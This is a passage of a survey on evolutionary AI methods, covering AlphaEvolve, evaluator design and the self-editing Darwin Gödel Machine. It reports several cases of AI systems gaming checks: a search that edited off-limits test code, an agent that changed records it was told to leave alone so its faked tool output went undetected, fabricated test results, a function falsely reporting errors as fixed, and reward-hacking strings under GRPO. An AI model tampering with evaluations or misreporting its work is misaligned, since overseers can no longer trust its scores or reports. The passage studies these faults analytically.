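In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a bank whose software approves fewer black applicants for mortgages, even though it never receives their race. If the software is a decision tree, an auditor might find that it relies on applicants' addresses. If it is a complicated neural network or the product of a genetic algorithm, they wrote, it may be "nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" it discriminates.

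That objection applies to gradient training as much as to evolution. It has also weakened as researchers have learned to interpret some of the neurons in large models. Their tools work on the finished weights, so they should work on an evolved network with the same architecture. Clune and Stanley's work with Kumar on the Picbreeder skull suggests that open-ended search may even produce tidier networks, though a single small network is little evidence about a mind.

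Yudkowsky's other objection concerns goals, and applies even if an evolved mind behaves perfectly in every test. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it did this by giving them desires for things like food, sex and status, rather than an overriding desire for descendants. Satisfying those desires used to lead to more descendants, but once people invented contraception, they could satisfy them without having children. Yudkowsky drew this distinction in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), and in *AGI Ruin* (2022) he applied it to AI training in general. Selection can act only on behaviour in the conditions that occur during training, so it may preserve any goal that leads to good behaviour there. De Garis's line-motion detector had the same weakness on a small scale, because its tests could not distinguish detecting motion from detecting a complete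 line.

Quintin Pope argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that natural selection is a poor analogy for current training. Evolution could change only the genome, and each brain then learned on its own. By Cotra's figures, the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, while a brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, so genes cannot specify most of what a person learns. AI developers adjust a model's weights directly, and can choose its training data and correct the model during training.

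This is a reasonable defence of ordinary gradient training, but it doesn't help Clune's proposal much. An AI-generating algorithm would again have an outer search that designs learners and an inner process in which they learn, often in environments that no person chose. This would be much closer to the case that worries Yudkowsky, and so would agents that rewrite their own code, if selection acts only on their test scores.

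Some evidence suggests that evolution strategies are less likely than other methods to exploit flaws in the reward. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for answers of the right length, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. It did so both with no penalty for departing from the original model and with a small one, but not with larger penalties. Evolution strategies produced no such answers in any reported run, even without a penalty. The researchers attribute this to the method rewarding many slightly altered versions of the model together, since a trick that depends on exact weights fails in most of them. A trick that tolerates small changes to the weights would survive this averaging, which would not protect against a fault in the score itself. Layzell's radio receivers, for example, scored well whenever there were computers nearby.

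Clune accepted that AI-generating algorithms might be more dangerous than the manual path, because people would understand less about what they produced. He argued for discussing them openly so that researchers could prepare. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman described a basic conflict between control and creativity. Stanley and Lehman had argued for years that a fixed objective often leads a search away from the discoveries needed to reach it. But without a fixed objective, engineers have less to check the search's products against. Tighter limits on what the search may produce would make it safer but would also exclude some of the inventions it is meant to find.

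## AlphaEvolve and program evolution guided by language models

Besides using evolution strategies to change a language model's weights, researchers use language models to write the mutations in an evolutionary search over programs. In 2023, Google DeepMind showed with a system called FunSearch that this method could produce new and provably correct mathematics. FunSearch evolved one short function at a time. Google DeepMind (2025) announced its successor, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. AlphaEvolve can evolve a whole file with hundreds of lines.

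### How the loop works

A user gives AlphaEvolve a starting program, with markers around the parts that may change, and an evaluator. The evaluator is the fitness function, a piece of code that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

1. The system picks a parent from its database of scored programs, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
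2. It puts these programs, their scores and the user's instructions into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes an edit, usually by quoting the lines to remove and writing the lines to replace them.
4. The system applies the edit, and the evaluator runs the new program. Easy tests come first, so a bad program fails quickly.
5. The new program and its scores go into the database.

If the database kept only the highest scorers, it would soon fill with near copies of one program. AlphaEvolve avoids this with ideas from two older methods. An island model splits the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. MAP-Elites sorts candidates by some feature other than score and keeps the best in each category. It might keep the best program under 50 lines, the best between 50 and 100, and the best above 100. A 30-line program that scores 70 then survives alongside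 a 120-line program that scores 90, and a later edit may build on either.

AlphaEvolve differs from earlier evolutionary searches mainly in how it edits programs. Random changes usually break a program, but a language model trained on a great deal of working code can write several lines that are useful only together. In one search, the model added a penalty for values not close to an integer or half-integer, along with a schedule that strengthened the penalty over time. Random mutation would almost never produce both at once. FunSearch also used language models, but they were smaller and received less information, and it needed millions of samples where AlphaEvolve needs thousands.

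AlphaEvolve gets its variation from a language model trained largely on human writing. The knowledge the model gained from that writing makes AlphaEvolve weaker evidence for the argument from natural evolution, which relies on variation that nobody directs.

### Results against earlier baselines

| Task | Baseline | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 4×4 complex matrices | 49 multiplications | 48 |
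| Multiply a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix | 66 multiplications | 63 |
| Fit equal spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 spheres | 593 |
| Assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Rule already in use | 0.7% of all computing resources recovered |
| Choose block sizes for a matrix program used to train Gemini | Rule written by experts | 23% faster on average |
| Run the attention step of a language model | Compiler-optimised code | 32% faster |

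Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48. The percentage saved grows for larger matrices, which can be divided into blocks in the same way. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, five rounds of division take 48^5 multiplications instead of 49^5, or about 10% fewer. The new method uses complex numbers, which take more work to multiply than real ones, so it mainly benefits people who are already multiplying complex matrices.

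AlphaEvolve found this method indirectly, by evolving a search program that adjusted a table of coefficients until they formed a valid method. The evaluator rounded the coefficients to whole or half numbers so that the result would be exact. Anyone can check the table by algebra, but it doesn't show why 48 multiplications are enough. Engineers can therefore read the search program without understanding why the method it found works, much as Hillis could verify a sorting network that he couldn't explain.

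Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

### A scheduling rule that people can read

Google's scheduler has to choose a machine for each incoming job. If a machine runs out of processor capacity while it still has free memory, that memory is stranded. AlphaEvolve evolved this rule for ranking the machines that could run a job:

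score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. The scheduler favours the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 8 GB of memory:

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 8 | 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.9 |
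| C | 40 | 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |

An engineer can see that B comes last because the job would take half of its free cores but only an eighth of its free memory, and the last two terms of the formula penalise that imbalance. It is less obvious why all four terms should count equally, or why C should beat A, when a common packing rule is to fill nearly full machines first. The evidence for those choices is that the rule beat the existing one in a simulator, on recent workloads that the search had not used, and that measurements after Google introduced it everywhere agreed with the simulation.

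Google also had a solution based on deep reinforcement learning, which would have used a neural network to rank machines. Engineers chose the evolved code because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. The evolved rule ranks only machines that the scheduler has already found suitable, so a bad score can waste capacity but can't send a job to one that couldn't run it.

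The rule for training Gemini is safe for a similar reason. It chooses how to divide a large matrix multiplication into blocks, and a poor choice makes the calculation slower but not wrong. Google's engineers collected matrix shapes from real use, gave half of them to the search, and tested the rule on the other half. The rule reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

### How engineers checked the products

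AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit in Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Google's chips for machine learning. The circuit's designers had already optimised it heavily, but AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits by editing its description in Verilog, the language hardware engineers normally use. The change had to be verified, which chip designers can do with formal equivalence checkers, and the TPU designers confirmed that it was correct. This was easy because the edit was small and in a familiar language. The discovery was modest, since the ordinary design tools independently found the same simplification at a later stage.

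During the search for faster attention code, the evaluator compared each candidate with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), Gorantala, Tong and other Google researchers used AlphaEvolve to speed up encryption software. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, but the calculations are extremely slow. The researchers ran the search on 100 chips for up to 24 hours. One central operation became 2.5 times as fast, and two others became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast.

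The researchers could explain where the speed came from. Deleting an instruction that converted numbers to an 8-bit format nearly halved the running time, the largest single gain. The conversion was unnecessary because the numbers were always between 0 and 255, and the chip's 16-bit format already stored those exactly. This is a much better explanation than anyone has for Layzell's oscillators, because we can also tell from it that the edit would be unsafe if the numbers could exceed that range.

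Gorantala and colleagues tested the evolved code by encrypting random inputs, running the code on them, decrypting the results and comparing them with the right answers. A programmer reviewed the best version before adding it to the library. They would like a program to prove that the old and new code are equivalent, but they call this an unsolved problem for software of this kind. They also warn that AI-written cryptographic code may leak secrets through side channels, such as its running time, a flaw that comparing outputs would not reveal.

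Feedbagel's *AlphaEvolve* summarises a later update from the AlphaEvolve team, which reports that the system has become a regular part of Google's infrastructure and helps design the next generation of TPUs. One of its circuits was "counterintuitive" but efficient, and engineers built it into the chip. In two days, the system also found cache management rules that would previously have taken people months to find.

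### How readable are evolved programs?

Evolved programs can be hard to follow even in a familiar language, so some researchers make readability part of the score. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors. Their data came from 411 people and several models, who each played 300-round games against simple bots. Each program had two scores. One measured how well it predicted moves in games held back from fitting, and the other was its Halstead effort, an estimate of how hard code is to understand:

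effort = (n₁ / 2) × (N₂ / n₂) × N × log₂(n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of different operators, such as + and =, and n₂ is the number of different operands, such as variables. N₂ is the total number of times operands appear, and N is the total for operators and operands together. The line "x = a + b × a" has three different operators, three different operands, four operand appearances and seven total appearances, so its effort is 1.5 × 1.33 × 7 × 2.58, or about 36.

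The search produced programs with different trade-offs between accuracy and effort, and the researchers examined the simplest of the most accurate ones. The programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro both learned which moves succeeded and made predictions about the opponent. The Gemini program made more sophisticated predictions, which fits the model's higher win rate.

Wang and colleagues caution that a program can predict behaviour without matching the mechanism that causes it. Halstead effort counts symbols and ignores their meaning, so replacing every variable name with a random word would make a program much harder to read but leave its score unchanged.

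Some evolved programs are simple but uninformative. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to search for grids of 0s and 1s with as many 1s as possible in which no three rows and three columns meet only in 1s. For less than $30 per grid size, they established three exact maximums and 41 new lower bounds. Of the seven programs they examined most closely, two did little except print a finished grid. These two are easy to read and their output is easy to check, but they contain no method for building grids of other sizes. Two others built the grid from a repeating pattern, which a mathematician might generalise.

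Following an entire run is harder than reading its final program. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how eight engineers and researchers explored a run of 50 programs in an existing interface. They felt overwhelmed by the code and scores, and could not find the idea behind each program, which was what they most wanted to know. A ninth expert, a coauthor of the paper, had been copying programs into ChatGPT to ask what they did.

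EvoMaestro, the interface that Liang and colleagues built in response, summarises each program's strategy and lets users compare programs at several levels of detail. Users can also suggest an idea in plain language, merge two programs, ban an unpromising line of search or slow the run. In a study with 12 participants, it improved understanding and reduced mental workload compared with the existing interface. But a language model writes the explanations, and they can accurately describe what an edit was meant to do even if the score rose for a different reason. To find out why it rose, users still have to run a test, such as removing the edit.

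### Do evolved programs work elsewhere?

Program evolution has also returned to FPGAs, but now it usually changes the design software instead of the circuit. To put a circuit on an FPGA, the open-source program VPR groups the circuit's components, places the groups on the chip and routes the connections between them. In *VPR-Evolve*, Wu, Jafri and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents rewrite VPR separately for each of five circuits, then ran each new version on the other four.

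Standard VPR scores 1,000, and each point below that is a 1% improvement in a weighted average of the circuit's delay (50%), wire length (20%) and VPR's running time (30%).

| VPR version evolved for | On LU8 | On bgm | On sv2 | On LU32 | On mcml |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LU8 | 995 | 994 | 995 | 990 | 990 |
| bgm | 992 | 999 | 1,011 | 993 | Not completed |
| sv2 | 991 | 997 | 986 | 987 | 991 |
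| LU32 | 993 | 1,003 | 993 | 993 | 992 |
| mcml | 993 | 995 | 994 | 988 | 973 |

Of the 19 transfers that finished, 17 beat standard VPR. Some of the edits must be general improvements, because the version evolved for LU8 did better on bgm than the version evolved for bgm. The best score, 973 on mcml, is less impressive than it looks because about 24 points of the 27-point improvement come from a shorter running time. Standard VPR usually failed to route mcml before a 50-minute time limit.

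Each evolved version can replace standard VPR in an engineer's workflow, but the engineer can't tell in advance whether it will help with a new circuit. Reading the edits may give some idea. The version for mcml adds only 27 lines and removes nine. Its most useful edit changed how VPR discounts distant components when forming groups, replacing a rule made of separate pieces with a smooth bell curve. A log records the measured effect of every edit the agents tried, including those they rejected. According to the log, the bell curve reduced the delay from 47.9 to 46.7 nanoseconds, but the engineer still has to work out why it suits this circuit.

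Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GoalEvolve*, ran a similar test with OpenROAD, open-source software for designing conventional chips. They evolved its code on one design, an encryption circuit called AES, then used the evolved code unchanged on seven others. Timing improved on all seven, by an average of 47%, and total power fell on six. However, in six of the seven cases, code evolved for the design itself came closer to the design's targets than the code evolved on AES.

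The timing result is surprising because the same code had made timing worse on AES, where the total lateness of signals rose from 12.4 to 15.6 nanoseconds in exchange for much lower power. The AES results alone would therefore have been a poor guide to the code's effect elsewhere.

*Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) finds that programs transfer better when the prompt used during the search tells the language model which component's changes affected which measurement. Engineers use the same kind of information to debug modular designs. The paper attributes the improvement both to this information and to showing the model more measurements.

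### Is the evolution necessary?

To test whether a good language model could find the same programs without a database or selection, Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time. Results on both tasks they tried were clearly worse than with the full system. But repeated prompting of this kind is a weak alternative to evolution, because each attempt was a single edit to a simple program.

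In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each. The first method asked a model to write a complete program many times and picked the best. The second worked in rounds, showing the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors. Neither used scores to choose which programs to build on. The first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and the second on six.

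Changing the problem's formulation mattered more than changing the search. One of the nine problems is to minimize a bound, which AlphaEvolve had lowered from 0.3523 to 0.3521. All three of the researchers' methods matched that result. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions, all three reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so the exact counts could easily change. The effect of the new formulation is harder to dismiss, and it agrees with *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which reports that a better formulation or a hint about a relevant theorem sometimes decided whether AlphaEvolve made progress.

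An experiment on circle packing shows how easily people can give evolution too much credit. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) used a loop with no population or islands. A language model rewrote the single best program, and the system kept the new version if it scored higher. The task was to pack circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. For $28, the loop produced ten record packings of between 101 and 114 circles.

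But the starting program beat all ten records before any evolution took place, and it accounts for roughly three quarters of the total improvement. The old records were also weak. The one for 102 circles was lower than the one for 101, so adding a tiny circle to the packing of 101 would have beaten it. Most of the evolutionary improvement came from the first five rounds, which cost about $5. The other $23 raised the combined score by only 0.02, from 59.96 to 59.98.

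Records of other runs suggest that much of the later work is inefficient. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four systems and found that about 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines the same lineage had previously deleted. The researchers also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and adjusted only their numerical settings, using an ordinary optimiser and 24 tests. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best program from the whole run. Evolution may therefore be most useful early on, when it changes a program's structure, and a method that needs less computation can often do the rest.

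Evolution did better in other controlled comparisons. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolved programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among its users. With 64 proposals per run, evolution kept finding better programs, while repeated prompting improved little after the first few. Liu and colleagues compared GoalEvolve with OpenAI's Codex, which repeatedly edited and tested the same code without GoalEvolve's records and diagnoses. GoalEvolve did better on seven of nine measurements when both had the same number of full tests on three designs. Its average timing advantage of 26% came mostly from one design. Codex also built on its own earlier results, so this comparison tests the value of organised feedback rather than of evolution.

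Budget size may explain some of the disagreement. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an experiment in which the ranking of search strategies reversed as the budget changed. It also cites an audit of 27 systems that evolve code and settings for recommendation and ranking, none of which had been compared with random search on an equal budget. Developers continue to propose both more elaborate systems and simpler ones. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system with island populations, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, while *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) presents its method as a simpler and better alternative to evolution.

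The language model, the formulation of the problem and the evaluator seem to matter more than exactly how programs are selected. Building on earlier programs probably helps most when a good solution needs more successive improvements than the model can write in one attempt.

### What the evaluator has to get right

AlphaEvolve works only on problems whose solutions a computer can score, which excludes anything that needs experiments by hand. Even in mathematics, writing the evaluator can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often recognised a missing constraint only after seeing results.

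A program can also do well on the tests it evolved with and badly on others. Pelleriti and colleagues ran programs evolved for programming contests on the contests' hidden tests. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points over the run, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its score on the public tests had risen.

Language models are also good at finding gaps in the evaluator. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) evolved rules for deciding which stored information a language model should discard to save memory. The evaluator did not fully check the form of each program's output, and the search exploited this gap in two ways. In a longer run, the search changed the test code at step 1,264. The user had marked that code as off limits, but the software that applied the edits did not enforce the markers.

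Engineers can prevent that fault by rejecting any edit outside the permitted lines. Sander went further and checked every circle packing with a separate program that shared no code with the solver. This works well for circles because a few inequalities fully define a valid packing. There is no such definition of a correct rule for discarding stored information, because whether the rule discarded the right things depends on what the language model is asked next.

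## The Darwin Gödel Machine and agents that evolve their own code

In AlphaEvolve, the evolving program is separate from the software that proposes the edits. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed much of that separation in *Darwin Gödel Machine* by evolving a coding agent that edits its own code. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. They tested each new version on programming tasks and kept an archive of versions that could become the parents of later ones. Clune, who had proposed AI-generating algorithms six years earlier, was a coauthor.

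### From proofs to tests

The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003. His essay *2006* (2007) explains that the machine's software contains axioms describing its hardware, the software itself, its goal and whatever is known about its surroundings. A proof searcher goes through pairs of proofs and programs, and the machine changes itself only after the searcher finds a proof that using the paired program to rewrite the software will bring the machine closer to its goal. *Goedel Machines* includes a theorem that every such rewrite is globally optimal, within the limits that Kurt Gödel discovered on what a formal system can prove.

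Nobody can write down the axioms needed to prove that a change will help a language model. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a testing tool may not help a coding agent. A tool that suits one kind of project may confuse the agent on others, and its effect also depends on how the model was trained. Vasicek and Sekanina could prove that each edit to a circuit was safe because the circuit only had to keep doing the same thing. Zhang and colleagues wanted the agent to improve, so they tested changes instead of requiring a proof.

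### How the agent edits itself

The first agent was deliberately simple. It had one tool for running commands and another for viewing files or overwriting them completely, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote its edits. Each cycle had five steps:

1. The system picked a parent from the archive.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, read the record of a task that the parent had failed and proposed a general improvement.
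3. The parent carried out the proposal on a copy of its own code, which became the child.
4. The child attempted ten programming tasks, and more if it did well.
5. If the child could still edit code, it joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The chance of picking a parent was proportional to this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

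An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick it. The rule gives unpromising versions a chance, which turned out to be useful because two ancestors of the best agent on one set of tasks had scored lower than their parents.

### What 80 edits achieved

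Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 cycles on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems reported in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot of exercises in six programming languages. Its success rate rose from 20% to 50% on a sample of SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on all of Polyglot. On the same SWE-bench tasks, the best human-designed open-source agent with independently checked results scored 51%.

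These scores are now out of date. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, reached 93.3% on Polyglot with a successor to the system and a newer language model. The comparisons between the original system and simplified versions of it have more lasting value. In these comparisons, the Polyglot scores are for the 50 tasks used during the search.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
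|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad edit handicapped every later agent, and the system made no progress on Polyglot. Self-modification also helped, since evolved agents were better editors than the starting agent. In the full system, 51% of child agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit.

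The comparison is not quite fair, because a full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while runs without the archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000. But the version in which the starting agent made every edit improved little after the early stages, so spending more on it might not have helped.

The best agent's score on Polyglot was also partly luck. It solved 38% of the 50 tasks used to select it but only 30.7% of the full set. The starting agent did about equally well on both, so the best agent's gain over it shrank from 24 percentage points to 16.5.

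Zhang and colleagues then tested the evolved agents with other language models. On SWE-bench, the gains carried over well. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19% of tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, they solved 23% and 33%. On Polyglot, where the agent had evolved using o3-mini to solve the tasks, its advantage with two Claude models was only about one percentage point, or three tasks out of 225. Either the edits specifically suited o3-mini, or the other models needed them less.

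Transfer between tasks was uneven too. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself, but the Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%. An agent evolved mainly on Python exercises did about as well in other languages as one evolved on all six languages.

### Edits that people can read

Six edits led from the starting agent to the best one on SWE-bench:

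1. Reject a solution that changes nothing, or only test files, and try again.
2. View a chosen range of lines instead of a whole file.
3. Replace one exact piece of text instead of overwriting the file.
4. Summarise the older part of a conversation when it gets too long for the model.
5. Produce up to three candidate solutions, test them, and have a language model choose one.
6. Show the model its earlier attempts and their test results, and ask it to choose only when candidates tie.

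Any programmer can read these edits, which are in ordinary Python and resemble what a human engineer might have added. Each also began as a written proposal, so there is a record of what it was meant to do, whereas Layzell had no comparable record for his oscillators.

It is harder to say why an edit raised the score. Two agents in the archive received new tools for making small changes to a file. One kept the old editing command, added options for changing lines or words, and solved 23.3% of tasks. The other replaced the old command with one that swaps an exact piece of text, and solved 40.5%. Zhang and colleagues present these as different implementations of the same idea. But the second agent had also inherited the ability to view part of a file, which the first lacked, so the editing tool may not explain the whole difference. A tool's value also depends on how well the language model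 uses it, which nobody can tell from reading the Python code.

### What the record of ancestors revealed

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to correct a fault in the agent. In long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool's output, such as a list of passed tests, without running the tool. The researchers scored each version from 0 to 2 by how well it avoided this on three tasks.

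One version got a perfect 2.0, but the fault was still there. The agent had changed a part of its own records that it had been told to leave alone, so that the scoring program could no longer detect the fault. Another version had reduced the fault but scored only 1.67, so selection by score alone would have favored the version that hid it.

The difference was easy to see in the archive, which stores each version's parent and the exact code that changed. The version with the perfect score was two edits away from the starting agent, and the second edit contained the change to the records. The ancestors of the other version had first improved the way they logged tool use, then tried several ways of removing the false output. Thompson and Layzell had also found their best clue in an ancestor, but the mutations that produced it looked irrelevant on a logic diagram, whereas the relevant edit here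 was a few lines of readable code.

A person has to read an archive for it to explain anything. Readers would likely be suspicious of a perfect score after two edits, but they might not notice a similar trick that gained two points somewhere among 80 versions. Hiding the scoring code from the agent also helped, since the researchers saw this kind of cheating more often when the agent could read that code.

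### Judging an agent by its descendants

Choosing parents by score assumes that an agent that solves more tasks is also better at improving itself. SICA, the system in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), relies on this assumption even more heavily because it always edits the best agent so far, judged by a score that gives half its weight to performance and a quarter each to cost and speed.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested the assumption by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. The correlations were weak, between 0.27 and 0.44. Their own system therefore judges an agent by its whole family:

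estimate = tests passed by the agent and all its descendants / tests they attempted

Suppose agent X passes six tests out of ten, and its two children pass four and two. Agent Y passes only four, but its two children pass six and five. The Darwin Gödel Machine would pick X nearly three times as often as Y. The new estimate combines each agent's results with its children's, which gives 12/30 (40%) for X and 15/30 (50%) for Y, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to pick Y. It adds some randomness to the choice, most of all for families with few results. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, estimates of this kind had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with the best score among an agent's other descendants.

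The researchers gave all three systems the same starting agent and up to 800 tests.

| System | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench is only two tasks out of 60. Its saving in time is more convincing, although some of it comes from running edits and tests in parallel. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, it raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. On related tasks it had never seen, the improved agent scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its starting version.

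Wang and colleagues also proved that a system could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine if it had an exact measure of how good each agent's best descendant would be, provided that tests were repeatable and proofs used no resources. Their own system only estimates this measure from past results, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) picks parents from a ranking built from pairwise comparisons, much as chess ratings are built from game results. It also describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves a reviewer alongside the agents to help score them. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) focuses mainly on the step after a parent is chosen. Its system compares successes, failures and past edits across the whole population before proposing a change, whereas most systems look only at the chosen parent's failures.

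### What stayed fixed

In the original system, evolution changed only the scaffold, the code around the language model that gives it tools and sets how many attempts it makes. The model's weights stayed fixed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine has the same restriction. As with AlphaEvolve, the model's coding ability came from gradient training, not from evolution. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent could in principle rewrite the program that trains its model, but they left this out because of the cost.

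Even so, a scaffold can matter a lot. Liu and colleagues raised the Polyglot score of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only its scaffold. With the same scaffold, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9%. The benefit on any particular benchmark may not last, since better models often do well with simpler scaffolds.

People had also written the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents and its instructions for proposing edits, and its agents could not change either. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the step that proposes edits part of the evolving program. They argued that the original system could get better at improving itself only because its test tasks and its self-editing both involved programming. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

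One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The original system's median score was 0, which rose to 0.59 after people rewrote its instructions for the task. The new system reached 0.71 without that help, although the difference between 0.71 and 0.59 was not statistically significant. Some of the gain came from learning the required answer format, which the starting agent always got wrong. On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as the original.

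Agents that had evolved on paper review and robot training were also much better than the starting agent at producing improved agents for a third task, grading solutions to mathematics problems. But the language model and the tests stayed fixed, and in the main experiments so did the rule for choosing parents. The researchers do not claim to have shown improvement that speeds itself up.

### Many edits in one program

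Each accepted edit becomes part of the program that the next edit changes. In the best SWE-bench agent, the fifth edit turned the retry loop that the first edit had added into a way to collect candidate solutions, and the sixth rewrote the loop again, so an engineer could no longer remove the first edit on its own.

The scores are too imprecise to show whether each individual edit helped. If an agent solves 40% of 60 tasks, the standard error is about six percentage points, so a slightly harmful edit can easily appear to help. To find out which edits the finished agent still needs, someone would have to remove each one and test the agent again.

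The published code also contains faults that selection did not remove. One edit in the ancestry of the best Polyglot agent changed a command for inserting text into a file. Text inserted at line 1 now ends up on line 2, though the command reports that it is on line 1, and nothing can be inserted above the first line. The agent has other ways to edit a file, so the fault may have had little effect on its benchmark score. It would matter more to an engineer who used the command in another program and relied on its description.

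Wang and colleagues reproduce an edit with a similar problem. It adds a function meant to repair errors automatically. When a module is missing, the function writes a message that it would install the module, but it installs nothing and returns a value that means the error has been fixed. The rest of the agent logs the message but ignores the value, so the mistake is harmless for now. If a later edit relied on the value, the agent would continue as if the error were fixed.

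Some of their agents also saved their edits in patch files, which mark added lines with a plus sign and removed lines with a minus sign. Later patches recorded changes to earlier patch files, which produced several layers of these signs. Wang and colleagues found the files "mind-bending" to work through by hand, even though they were a complete record of the changes.

More encouragingly, several of the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits came with automated tests, which a later version could use to check that it had not broken an earlier feature. However, selection doesn't directly reward an agent for keeping those tests. These examples come from a few published edits and do not show whether the code gets harder to maintain as it grows. A direct study would measure whether edits fail more often, or take longer to make, in older lineages.

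### Combining edits from different branches

Every child in the Darwin Gödel Machine has one parent, so a useful edit in one branch cannot reach another unless an agent invents it again. Copying the code across would often fail. For example, one of the two agents with new editing tools added options to the old editing command, and the other deleted that command. Merging both edits would leave options for a command that no longer existed.

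Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by transferring behaviour instead of code. Their system finds a task that agents from two lineages have both attempted, usually one where only one agent succeeded. It gives the records of both attempts to the agent that failed, which then writes its own version of whatever seems to have made the difference. Because the agent writes the new code for its own program, the code is less likely to clash with the rest of that program. The agent may still copy something that did not cause the other agent's success.

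They support the method with a mathematical model, in which an agent has L components, d of them faulty, and each task needs k components that all work:

chance of success = ((L − d) / L)^k

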